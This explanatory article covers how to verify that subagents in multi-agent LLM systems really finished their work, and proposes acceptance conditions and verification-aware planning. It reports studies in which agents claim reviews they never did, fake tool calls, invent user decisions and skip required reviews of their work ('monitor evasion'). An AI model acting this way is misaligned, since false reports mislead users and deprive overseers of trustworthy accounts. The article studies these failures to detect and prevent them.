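# Verifying that tasks are complete in multi-agent LLM systems

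## Agents, delegated tasks and what counts as finished

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several large language models (LLMs), or several copies of one, share a job. One of the models, or a conventional program, splits the job into parts and hands each part to a worker. The worker sends back a message when it stops, and the next step usually starts from that message, so someone or something has to decide whether the work took place. Many systems accept the message without checking it, which is risky. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in more than a third of the reports sampled.

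The problem is milder in conventional programs. A program that copies a file returns a code for success or failure, and fixed instructions set that code the same way every time. A language model generates its statement of success as it generates any other text, and the statement can be wrong even when every tool the model used worked properly.

### The loop inside an agent

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. A tool is a function the model can request by name, for example to run a shell command, search the web or edit a file. The model only produces text, so a program called the harness assembles the model's input, carries out its tool requests and records what happens. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

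*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the local machine, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The model responds with either a tool request or a message to the user. After a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, sometimes hundreds of times for one user request. The loop ends when the model writes a message without requesting another tool.

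One such message, in Bolin's example, is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". It tells the reader that a file was added, but it ends the loop and returns control to the user because the model requested no tool. The same would happen if the model had asked a question or if the file did not exist. The basic loop has no step that checks for the file.

A finished run leaves a trace (also called a transcript or trajectory), which is the ordered record of model calls, tool calls, results and messages. The trace can differ from the text available to the model when it writes its last message. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. An agent at the end of a long task may therefore be describing its early work from a condensed version.

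### Orchestrators and subagents

An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a job and assigns the parts, and a subagent is an agent that carries out one part. The assignment can range from a loosely worded sentence to a structured task record that states the goal and the test for success.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the orchestrator is itself a model in a loop, and it starts a subagent by calling a tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, the orchestrator sends the subagent a single prompt and receives only its final message, not its tool calls or their results. Unless the subagent is a "fork", which copies the conversation so far, it starts with no knowledge of that conversation, so the prompt has to contain every file path and earlier decision the subagent needs. LangChain, which makes another agent framework, documents the same arrangement.

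Subagents return summaries to save space in the orchestrator's context window, since a subagent may open dozens of files to answer one question. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to delegation in Codex, warns that test logs, stack traces and exploration notes bury useful information in the main conversation and make it less reliable over time, so it recommends returning summaries instead. An orchestrator that read every subagent's full trace would lose much of the benefit of delegating. However, a summary can be the same whether the subagent read forty files or thirty-seven.

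The full record is still available, since Claude Code stores subagent transcripts in separate files and a Codex user can open a subagent's thread and read it. Harnesses also catch some unfinished work automatically. Claude Code labels a subagent's output as partial when the subagent reaches its turn limit. OpenAI's setup guide, also titled *Subagents*, describes an experimental batch mode that gives each row of a spreadsheet to its own worker. Each worker has to call a reporting function exactly once, and Codex marks the row with an error if the worker exits without doing so. These safeguards detect runs that break off, but they don't detect a subagent that stops on its own and reports success without finishing the task.

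It is unclear whether orchestrating models make up for this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that the model can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The remark comes from a review of the draft card by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, but the evidence is early, and the company said it plans to analyse multi-agent settings in future.

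### Four meanings of "done"

When an orchestrator marks a part of the job as done, the word can stand for any of four facts:

- the agent says that it finished;
- the agent took the actions the task required;
- the required output or system state exists;
- the result serves the purpose the user had in mind.

On a good run all four hold, which makes it easy to treat them as one. They do come apart.

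An agent can say it finished a task without having taken the actions it required. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked agents to review sets of files that fit in the context window, then compared each final response with the trace. Some agents claimed a complete review when the trace showed they had never opened some of the files. The study counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the model, so skimming a file did not count as skipping it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, contains a subtler case. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program for repairing code repositories produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run.

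An agent can take the correct action without producing the required result. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents to copy a file to a named site in a data service that spans independently operated storage sites, and to confirm that it arrived. The task had a 30-second deadline, and in some runs they added a 35-second delay to the transfer. An agent could then make the right call, the service could accept it, and every health indicator could stay green, but the file would still not arrive before the deadline. In other cases, a model supplied the site's human-readable label where the service required an internal identifier. The service accepted that call too, but the target did not change. Whether such an agent "took the required action" is debatable, but checking the target site shows whether the file is there.

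An agent can also produce the required state without helping the user. In one of the real conversations that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and search again to see all the serious findings. The default had changed, but the search page sent its own limit of 100 with every request, so the change had no effect on the user's searches. A test of whether the default limit is 20,000 would pass, but a test of whether the search page returns every serious finding would fail, and it is hardly more difficult to run. Describing the required state better would close gaps like this one, but others remain because nobody foresaw what the user would need.

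An item on the list also doesn't necessarily depend on the one above it. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The run failed the test's written criteria but, in the company's view, gave the user a better solution. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) discusses work by Cao and colleagues on "corrupt success", in which an agent reaches the correct end state but skips required policy checks or fabricates communications.

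Studies of false reports differ in what they check the report against. Smyth and colleagues compare the agent's report with the actions in its trace. Advani compares it with the state of the system, as when a customer-service agent says it has processed a refund but the database has no record of one. An agent that skips three files, claims to have read them and still turns in a correct review has misreported its actions, although its output is fine. If an agent takes every step and announces a refund that never posts, the error is in the reported outcome. Either could count as a false completion, meaning a completion report (the agent's own statement that it has finished) for a task the agent did not complete. Whether it does depends on what the task required.

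### Forty invoices: an invented example

Suppose a company has a folder of 40 supplier invoices totaling $80,000. An orchestrator asks subagent A to extract the total of each invoice into a table, subagent B to load the table into a ledger database, and subagent C to write a summary for the finance team. A reads 37 invoices, writes 37 rows and reports that all 40 are done. The three unread invoices come to $9,200.

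| Subagent | Completion report | What is the case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Extracted the totals of all 40 invoices | A read 37 invoices, and the table has 37 rows |
| B | Loaded the whole table into the ledger, no errors | True; the ledger holds 37 entries worth $70,800 |
| C | 40 invoices, $70,800 in total, $1,770 on average | The 40 invoices come to $80,000, or $2,000 on average |

The orchestrator sees only A's message about its work, so it tells B that the table is ready. B loads every row into the database without error and accurately reports that it has done so. A check on the task the orchestrator gave B would rightly pass. C gets the number of invoices from the orchestrator, which got it from A, and the sum from the ledger. C then divides the sum by the number of invoices, and the resulting average is wrong both for the 40 invoices and for the 37, whose real average is about $1,914.

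The orchestrator now has three reports of success and tells the user that all 40 invoices are in the ledger. Yang and colleagues warn that later steps and agents can build on a wrong assumption about the current state in this way. The error began as a false statement about reading files and ended as missing ledger entries and a wrong average, and nothing in C's summary links them to A.

The folder holds 40 files, but A's trace contains only 37 reads, and the table and the ledger have 37 rows each. These counts were evidence of the omission from the start, but the orchestrator never had them in its context. In a worse variant, A fills in the three missing rows with plausible amounts. The table and the ledger then both have 40 rows, and the gap can be found only by checking the trace or the invoices.

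### False reports without intent to deceive

A may have made an honest mistake. A tool may have cut off its output partway through the last batch of files, or compaction may have reduced the record of the reads to a line about processing the invoices. A may also have mistaken a list of 40 file names for 40 completed extractions.

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a summary line that ended "No fixes applied", and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It did run the tests and push the branch, but it pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy, so the pull request the user cared about didn't change. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents repair broken live systems,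 has a separate failure class for repairs that worked when the agent declared success but not afterwards. In such cases, the agent may have checked the system, found it working and reported that accurately.

Training may push in the same direction. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. The graders used in training may have been unable to tell finished work from a convincing account of it, and so rewarded convincing accounts. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would show up only on longer, more tedious jobs. Neither explanation requires a plan to deceive, but falsification that looks deliberate does occur. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into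 an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their traces. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Three invoices are missing from the ledger whether A misread, lost track or lied, and anyone can confirm this by comparing files, rows and recorded actions, without knowing what A intended. The cause does matter when deciding which evidence to trust. A careless agent's trace is still accurate, but if an agent might tamper with its own records, checking it requires evidence stored where it cannot write. Orzechowski and colleagues built a checker that partly meets this requirement by reading the storage sites directly, outside the agent's session. However, they designed and tested it for agents that make mistakes and left agents that try to evade it out of scope.

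## How often agents report work they did not do

Four studies from 2026 measured how often agents give false accounts of their work, with headline figures from about 2% to more than 80%. The studies disagree less than this range suggests, because they count different things and divide by different totals. The most detailed figures come from OverclaimBench, the set of file-review tasks on which Smyth and colleagues compared agents' reports with their traces.

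### File reviews in OverclaimBench

In each of the five tasks, an agent receives a folder of files and must write a one-page brief and state the scope of its review. The researchers planted defects in the files to see whether an incomplete review would miss anything important.

| Task | Files to review | What the brief should cover | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 100 | The main risks in a billing service | 4 |
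| Infrastructure review | 100 | What to fix first in a cloud configuration | 1 |
| Release check | 221 | Whether to release a payments service | 4 |
| Proof review | 240 | Whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 3 |
| Sprint planning | 519 | Which backlog items a software team should do next | 3 |

The tasks are long but feasible. No tools are broken, and the largest set of files fills only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. Smyth and colleagues ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, with 20 runs of each task per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

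To measure coverage, a program searched the tool results in each trace and counted a file as "touched" if it found one unique line from that file. Lines read by a subagent counted, but file names and paths did not. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

When a run left a file untouched, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's final reply and saved report with the list of untouched files. It chose one of three labels:

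- *Admission*: the agent disclosed the gap. Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread proofs as the main gap.
- *Omission*: the agent neither disclosed the gap nor explicitly claimed full coverage. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.
- *Overclaim*: the agent falsely claimed full coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening one.

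Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). The judge labeled 409 of these as overclaims, 213 as omissions and 152 as admissions. Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions "misleading", and together they made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The models' reports also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 overclaimed in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but did not mention the unfinished work in 54. Opus 5 overclaimed in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and never omitted the unfinished work without also overclaiming. A study that counted only explicit false claims would make Grok-4.6 look much more honest than Opus 5, although Grok-4.6 misled the reader more often.

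To test the judge, Smyth and colleagues had it label each incomplete run eight times. It gave the same label every time for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were between omission and overclaim, so the combined rate for the two is more stable than either rate alone. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still be repeating the same errors.

The false claims often hid real problems. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects, while agents that overclaimed missed 58.2%. The tasks varied in difficulty, so some of this gap may reflect which tasks drew the most overclaims. Missed defects were much more clearly linked to what the agents had read. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Runs in which agents admitted to unfinished work missed even more defects (76.8%) than runs with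 overclaims, but their users knew that someone still had to check.

An agent can also read a file without checking it. In a side test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the flawed step in its correct form, approved the proof, and said it had checked the argument line by line. A coverage measure can't detect this kind of false report.

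These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agent work in general. There are only five tasks, and the researchers developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. They also used large, nested sets of files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

### When subagents do the reading

Delegation could make overclaiming less or more common. Each subagent has fewer files to cover, but the orchestrator usually sees only summaries and may not know what its subagents skipped. In the main runs, Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 overclaimed in 55.8% of their incomplete reviews when they chose to use subagents, against 74.1% when they worked alone. These runs can't show whether delegation caused the difference, because the agents chose when to delegate and their choices varied by task.

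Smyth and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with six models, the same five tasks and 1,200 new runs. In half of the runs, they prompted the agent to give substantial parts of the work to subagents and combine the findings itself. In the other half, they told it not to use subagents. Agents launched at least one subagent in all 600 runs in the first group and in none of the runs in the second. The table shows each result with subagents forbidden, then with subagents required.

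| Model | Incomplete reviews per 100 runs | Misleading share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 → 57 | 60.8% → 84.2% | 27.7% → 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 → 6 | 75.0% → 83.3% | 69.7% → 95.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 → 22 | 64.9% → 100% | 54.7% → 75.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61 → 22 | 95.1% → 90.9% | 44.7% → 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75 → 64 | 93.3% → 100% | 41.3% → 51.3% |
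| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 → 24 | 95.7% → 100% | 61.7% → 82.7% |
| All six | 57 → 32.5 | 80.7% → 93.8% | 49.9% → 69.6% |

Requiring subagents improved the reviews. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of lines read rose from 67.0% to 87.3%, and every model reported more of the defects. But the models did not become more candid about the remaining gaps. Among incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose significantly for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. Across all six models, the number of honest admissions fell from 66 to 12.

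Users don't know in advance which reviews are incomplete, so the share of all runs that end in a misleading report also matters. Delegation reduced that share from 46% (276 of 600) to 30.5% (183 of 600) because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Sonnet 5 was an exception, with misleading reports rising from 45 to 48 per 100 runs. Delegation also made users less likely to be told about a gap when a review was incomplete.

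These results are not enough to conclude that delegating makes an orchestrator less honest. The incomplete reviews differ between the two groups, and those that remained under delegation may have had smaller gaps that were easier to overlook. Some of the percentages are also based on very few reviews, such as the 83.3% for Opus 5, which is five out of six.

The experiment also doesn't show whether orchestrators invented their false claims of full coverage or repeated them from subagents, because Smyth and colleagues pooled the reads of both. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. This suggests that repetition plays some part, but the card gives no rate. In one release check, however, Fable 5 used six subagents and, by its own account, rechecked their serious findings against the source code. The trace confirmed that the agents had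 touched all 221 files, and its report identified all four defects.

### What happens in real coding sessions

Two research groups looked for evidence from ordinary use in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a growing collection of about 6,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who opted into logging.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from these sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%), and two or more in 100 of those. They called a claim unfaithful if the session's records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could support. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. One author labeled the reports and another verified the labels. They don't offer the 37.2% as an estimate for the whole collection.

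Unfaithful claims include wrong file counts and mistaken explanations of bugs, as well as false reports of completion. To see which kinds occur, Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock client and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. In another, an agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version. The set contains only errors that users noticed, so it may underrepresent those that are hard to spot.

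Sorting out these errors took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes.

The research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 coding agent sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from its own use of coding agents (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). A judge model read each transcript and looked for "overselling", meaning statements that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence showed. It found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

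The study's headline figure of about 2% covers only the severe cases, in which the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. In one severe case, an agent used a broken tool to ask a user sixteen questions, got back only empty answers, and then saved a file of "decisions" that the user had never made. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" on a page it couldn't see without logging in.

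Transluce also measured "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens or skips a review of its work without permission. This occurred in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions and was severe in 1.9%. One orchestrator noticed that a subagent had failed, made the changes itself and then marked the work as a success, which it was not allowed to do. Almost half of the severe cases came from a single user whose sessions contained explicit review rules, while many other sessions had no review to evade.

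Yang and colleagues' figure of 37.2%, from human annotators, is reassuringly close to Transluce's 34.7%, from a judge model, but both describe the same pool of early adopters. In Transluce's own traffic, the same judge found overselling in 5.7% of sessions and severe overselling in 0.1%. Differences in users, tasks and models may have contributed to the gap, and the study doesn't separate their effects. The models in SWE-chat are also dated. Of the 4,788 sessions in the overselling count, 3,741 used Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer Claude models have superseded.

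### Why the rates differ so much

In the robotics benchmark *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the rate of false completion claims depends heavily on the denominator. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Astra) controlled robots in 30 simulated tasks, such as inserting a graphics card. An episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of time or turns. A separate program then scored the outcome from the logged movements, so the benchmark, like Advani's study, compares the agent's claim with the resulting state.

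Claude Code declared success in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. Across the same episodes, 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false. These percentages are lower because most claims came from episodes that succeeded. Out of every 100 Claude Code episodes, about 70 succeeded and 30 failed. The agent claimed completion in all 70 successes and about 25 of the failures, so about 25 of its 95 claims were false.

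| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading report | Runs that left a file untouched | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading report | All runs | 54.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | Completion claim | Failed episodes | 82.1% and 70.9% |
| Bai and colleagues | False claim | Completion claims | 26.0% and 21.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
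| Transluce | Any overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The share of completion reports an orchestrator receives that are false depends partly on how often tasks fail. Let *f* be the share of tasks that fail and *c* the share of failed tasks that the agent reports as complete. If the agent also reports every successful task as complete, the share of its completion reports that are false is *fc* / (*fc* + 1 − *f*). With Claude Code's figures (*f* = 0.30, *c* = 0.82), this is about 26%. If the same agent worked on easier tasks and failed only 5% of them, about 4% of its completion reports would be false, assuming *c* stayed the same.

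Even a 4% rate of false completion reports matters when a job has many parts. If ten subagents each report completion and their errors are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one report is false.

The studies also apply different standards. Yang and colleagues count a report as unfaithful if one detail is unsupported, even if the task succeeded. Bai and colleagues count a claim as false only if the task failed. Smyth and colleagues include reports that fail to mention a gap. Transluce found omissions hard to detect because spotting one requires checking the whole transcript, so its rates may be too low.

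### Why agents make false reports

The best-supported explanations concern training. One is that graders reward convincing accounts of work. Smyth and colleagues support this by citing OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI is well placed to know how it trained o3, but this is a developer's diagnosis, not a controlled experiment.

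Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate. This shows that a reward can teach a model to sound successful, though predicting tool results differs from carrying out a user's task.

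OpenAI tried to fix the problem in o3 by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The diagnosis behind that training could still be right, because a model that has learned to report that a task is impossible may not have learned to report that it stopped early.

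Anthropic looked for such behavior by using automated tools to review summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training Opus 5. The clearest problem was overconfident answers, including some in which the model guessed privately and then described an analysis it had never performed. The review also found some invented program output and file contents. It did not show that rewards caused the behavior.

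If the problem is instead that training tasks were too easy, false reports should become more common as tasks get harder. Smyth and colleagues point to METR's finding that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt says that giving agents difficult, hard-to-check work in long autonomous runs probably makes such problems more common. He says it also makes them more visible, so the pattern may partly reflect easier detection. The pattern would also fit the explanation about graders, since hard tasks are often hard to grade.

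Honest miscounting can explain only some of the cases. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Losing track of a few files cannot explain why an agent that opened one proof out of 240 would claim to have reviewed them all. Context limits are also unlikely to explain the proprietary models' claims, since the files fit in their context windows, but Smyth and colleagues could not rule out this explanation for the open-weight models.

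Agents sometimes have both the evidence and the ability to see that they failed. In a later analysis of 23 RUIBench tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge model only the final camera frames that the agent had already received. The judge recognized the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false completion claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge used the same underlying model as the agent. The agents had made most of these claims without taking another look. A robot can complete each movement and still fail the task, and telling the agent which individual grasps and placements had failed reduced the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

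It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models were more candid about incomplete reviews. But Anthropic measured a substantial improvement in how well Opus 5 disclosed its own bad or lazy behavior, and later reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous Anthropic models to falsely claim to have completed a task. Those results come from simulated scenarios that are useful mainly for comparing models, so they suggest progress but don't show how often a user will meet a false report.

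Whether a false report is accepted also depends on the design of the surrounding system. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied traces from several multi-agent frameworks and developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure grouped into problems of system design, problems between agents, and problems of task verification. The verification group covers systems that stop too early, check too little or not at all, or check incorrectly. These faults explain how a false claim gets accepted, though not why an agent makes it. Better training could make false reports rarer, but a system with any of these faults would still accept the ones that remained.

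## Task delegation compared with prompt chaining

A false completion report does the most damage when the next step has no other evidence of whether the work was done. This is normal in prompt chaining, where a program calls a model several times in a fixed order and puts the text from each call into the prompt for the next. Structured delegation gives each task a record with an identity, an owner, a status and an acceptance condition, which is a test, set before the work starts, that the task must pass to count as done.

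### The invoices, chained and delegated

The invoice job needs three prompts when run as a chain: one to extract the total of every invoice in the folder, one to enter the totals in the ledger, and one to write a summary. The program pastes the model's reply to each prompt into the next. It moves on after receiving any text, so it would continue even if the first reply were an apology or contained only 37 totals under the heading "Totals of all 40 invoices".

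To delegate the same job, the orchestrator or a person first writes a record for each part. The record for subagent A might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a program can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and owner | Task 1, subagent A | Link a bad row to a worker, or change the worker |
| Goal | Record the total of every supplier invoice | Pass it to the worker |
| Inputs | 40 files, listed by name | Compare the list with the output |
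| Output format | A table with one file name and one total per row | Refuse output it can't parse |
| Permitted actions | Read the folder, write one table | Block access to the ledger |
| Acceptance condition | Each listed file has exactly one row, and the total in that row appears in the file | Run the test |
| Budget | 200,000 tokens and two retries | Stop a run that overspends |
| Deadline | 5 p.m. | Reassign a stalled task |
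| Dependencies | None | Start the task at once |
| Status | Submitted | Hold back task 2 until this reads "accepted" |

When subagent A submits 37 rows, a program compares the file names and finds three missing. It can keep the 37 good rows and assign only the three missing files, either to A or to another agent. Subagent B's task depends on task 1, so the program does not start it. The program can do all of this even if no one notices that A's message was false.

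The record lists the 40 names because "all invoices in the folder" could change meaning if someone added a file during the run. Its condition counts the rows and also checks that each total appears in its file, since a row count alone would pass a table with three invented amounts. The condition would still pass a row in which A had copied the subtotal instead of the total, because the subtotal also appears in the file.

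Retrying is safe for an agent that only reads files, but an agent that writes to a ledger could enter the same rows twice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends reassigning a task automatically only where the system can undo a failure. If a high-stakes task has effects that the system can't undo, the paper recommends stopping the run or referring it to a person. It also recommends that an agent delegating part of its task grant only the access that part needs.

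*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) adds a similar record, called a delegation contract, to a communication protocol for agents. In its example, the delegator requests a summary of a quarterly report in at most 300 words, including revenue figures, with a limit of 6,000 tokens and $0.05. The contract also limits how many times agents may pass the task on. If a worker breaks a "fail closed" contract, the delegator's software returns an error and keeps the output as a partial result. Under "fail open", it accepts the output and logs the violation. The contract makes violations visible but doesn't prevent them, since it is optional and a worker whose software doesn't support it processes the task as usual.

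### Who writes the acceptance condition

Whoever needs the result, usually the user or the orchestrator, should write the completion test before the worker starts, rather than leaving it to the worker alone. If a worker has the wrong count of invoices in a folder, say 37, it will write a test for 37 rows and pass it. A worker that writes the test after finishing can also fit it to whatever it produced.

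Workers can still help set the completion criteria, because they may know more about what is testable. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness for building whole applications in which a worker agent proposed what it would build next and how to verify it. Before the worker wrote any code, a separate evaluator agent reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. One of these "sprint contracts" had 27 criteria for the level editor of a video game maker. A planner agent had written the overall specification, which was deliberately too general to test because a wrong technical detail could have spread into everything built afterwards. The evaluator's review helps, but two agents that run on the same model may misread a task in the same way.

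### Splitting a task until someone can check it

Some tasks are too vague or too large to have a useful acceptance condition. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a system delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the task until every part matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

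Subagent C's task, a summary for the finance team, can be split so that a program can check part of it. The orchestrator could first ask for the number of invoices, their sum and their average, which a program can recompute from the invoice table. It could then ask for a text that uses only those figures, and a program could check the text for any other numbers. Whether the finance team would find the summary clear would still be a matter of judgment, however finely the task was split.

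*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal and reports no experiments. *DelegateEval* (2026) applies the proposal's principle to agent platforms, testing whether their agents keep delivering verifiable results over a series of tasks.

Negotiating, writing contracts and verifying results all add overhead, so Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor" below which tasks are so short, predictable and unimportant that an agent should do them directly. They also acknowledge that a task such as designing a compelling logo usually needs a person to say what counts as good, that people can disagree about subjective work even with a precise rubric, and that some errors come to light long after a task is marked complete.

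Splitting a task can also make the result worse. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent team under matched computing budgets. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of crafting tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent crafted a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. An orchestrator could easily have written a completion check for each part, but the recipe and inventory parts were not worth delegating.

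A job can also fail when every part passes its own check. In the case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised the default query limit, which was easy to verify, but the search page ignored the new default. The whole job therefore needs an acceptance condition, as does each part. For the invoices, the condition for the whole job could be that the ledger matches the original files.

### VeriMAP: a planner that writes the checks

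Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a system that works much like this. In VeriMAP, the model that plans the job also writes the acceptance conditions:

1. The planner splits the job into subtasks, records which depend on which, and names every input and output.
2. For each subtask, it writes "verification functions", which are either Python tests or written instructions for a judge model. It can't see the benchmark's own tests.
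3. A cheaper model carries out each subtask. It sees its instructions and inputs but not the overall job.
4. A verifier runs all the functions for that subtask, and one failure is enough to fail it.
5. A coordinator sends failed work back with the error message. After three failed attempts it asks for a new plan, and after five rounds of planning it reports failure.

The main experiments used two models that are now old, GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the worker. Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP to each model working alone with the same tools, and to two simpler teams. MAP plans the work but doesn't check it. MAP-V adds a model that judges the work only against the subtask's instructions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

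| System | MultiHopRAG (news questions) | HumanEval (short programs) | BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | GSM8K (school math) | Olympiads (competition math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| MAP | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| MAP-V | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |
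| VeriMAP, one pass | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |

MAP is the closest system here to a prompt chain because each worker receives the raw text of earlier steps, although the planner writes new steps for every problem. It solved 57.2% of the school math problems, while its worker model solved 90.0% alone. Dividing these easy problems among agents that exchanged raw text made the results much worse, but VeriMAP scored higher than the worker model alone.

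VeriMAP's advantage over GPT-4.1 alone is less impressive. VeriMAP scored 9.8 points higher on the news questions, but it solved three more problems out of 74 on BigCodeBench-Hard and two more out of 500 on Olympiads.

The one-pass version shows that checks were only part of the benefit. It beat MAP by 32 points on school math even though, according to the paper's appendix, a failed check triggered neither a retry nor a new plan, and the faulty output went on to the next step. Acting on failed checks therefore can't explain the gap. The named, structured outputs may explain it, or the planner may make better plans when it has to state how to check each step, but Xu and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. Retries and new plans mattered more on hard problems, raising the score on Olympiads from 32.0% to 41.2%.

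On one competition problem, a specific check caught an error that a judge missed. The task was to find any value of *x* that is never a solution of an equation, whatever the value of a second variable, *a*. Workers in both MAP-V and VeriMAP answered −2 and 2. MAP-V's judge approved, but VeriMAP's planner had written a test that substituted each value into the original equation. The equation holds for every *a* when *x* = −2, so the test failed, and VeriMAP's worker gave the correct answer, 2, on the next attempt.

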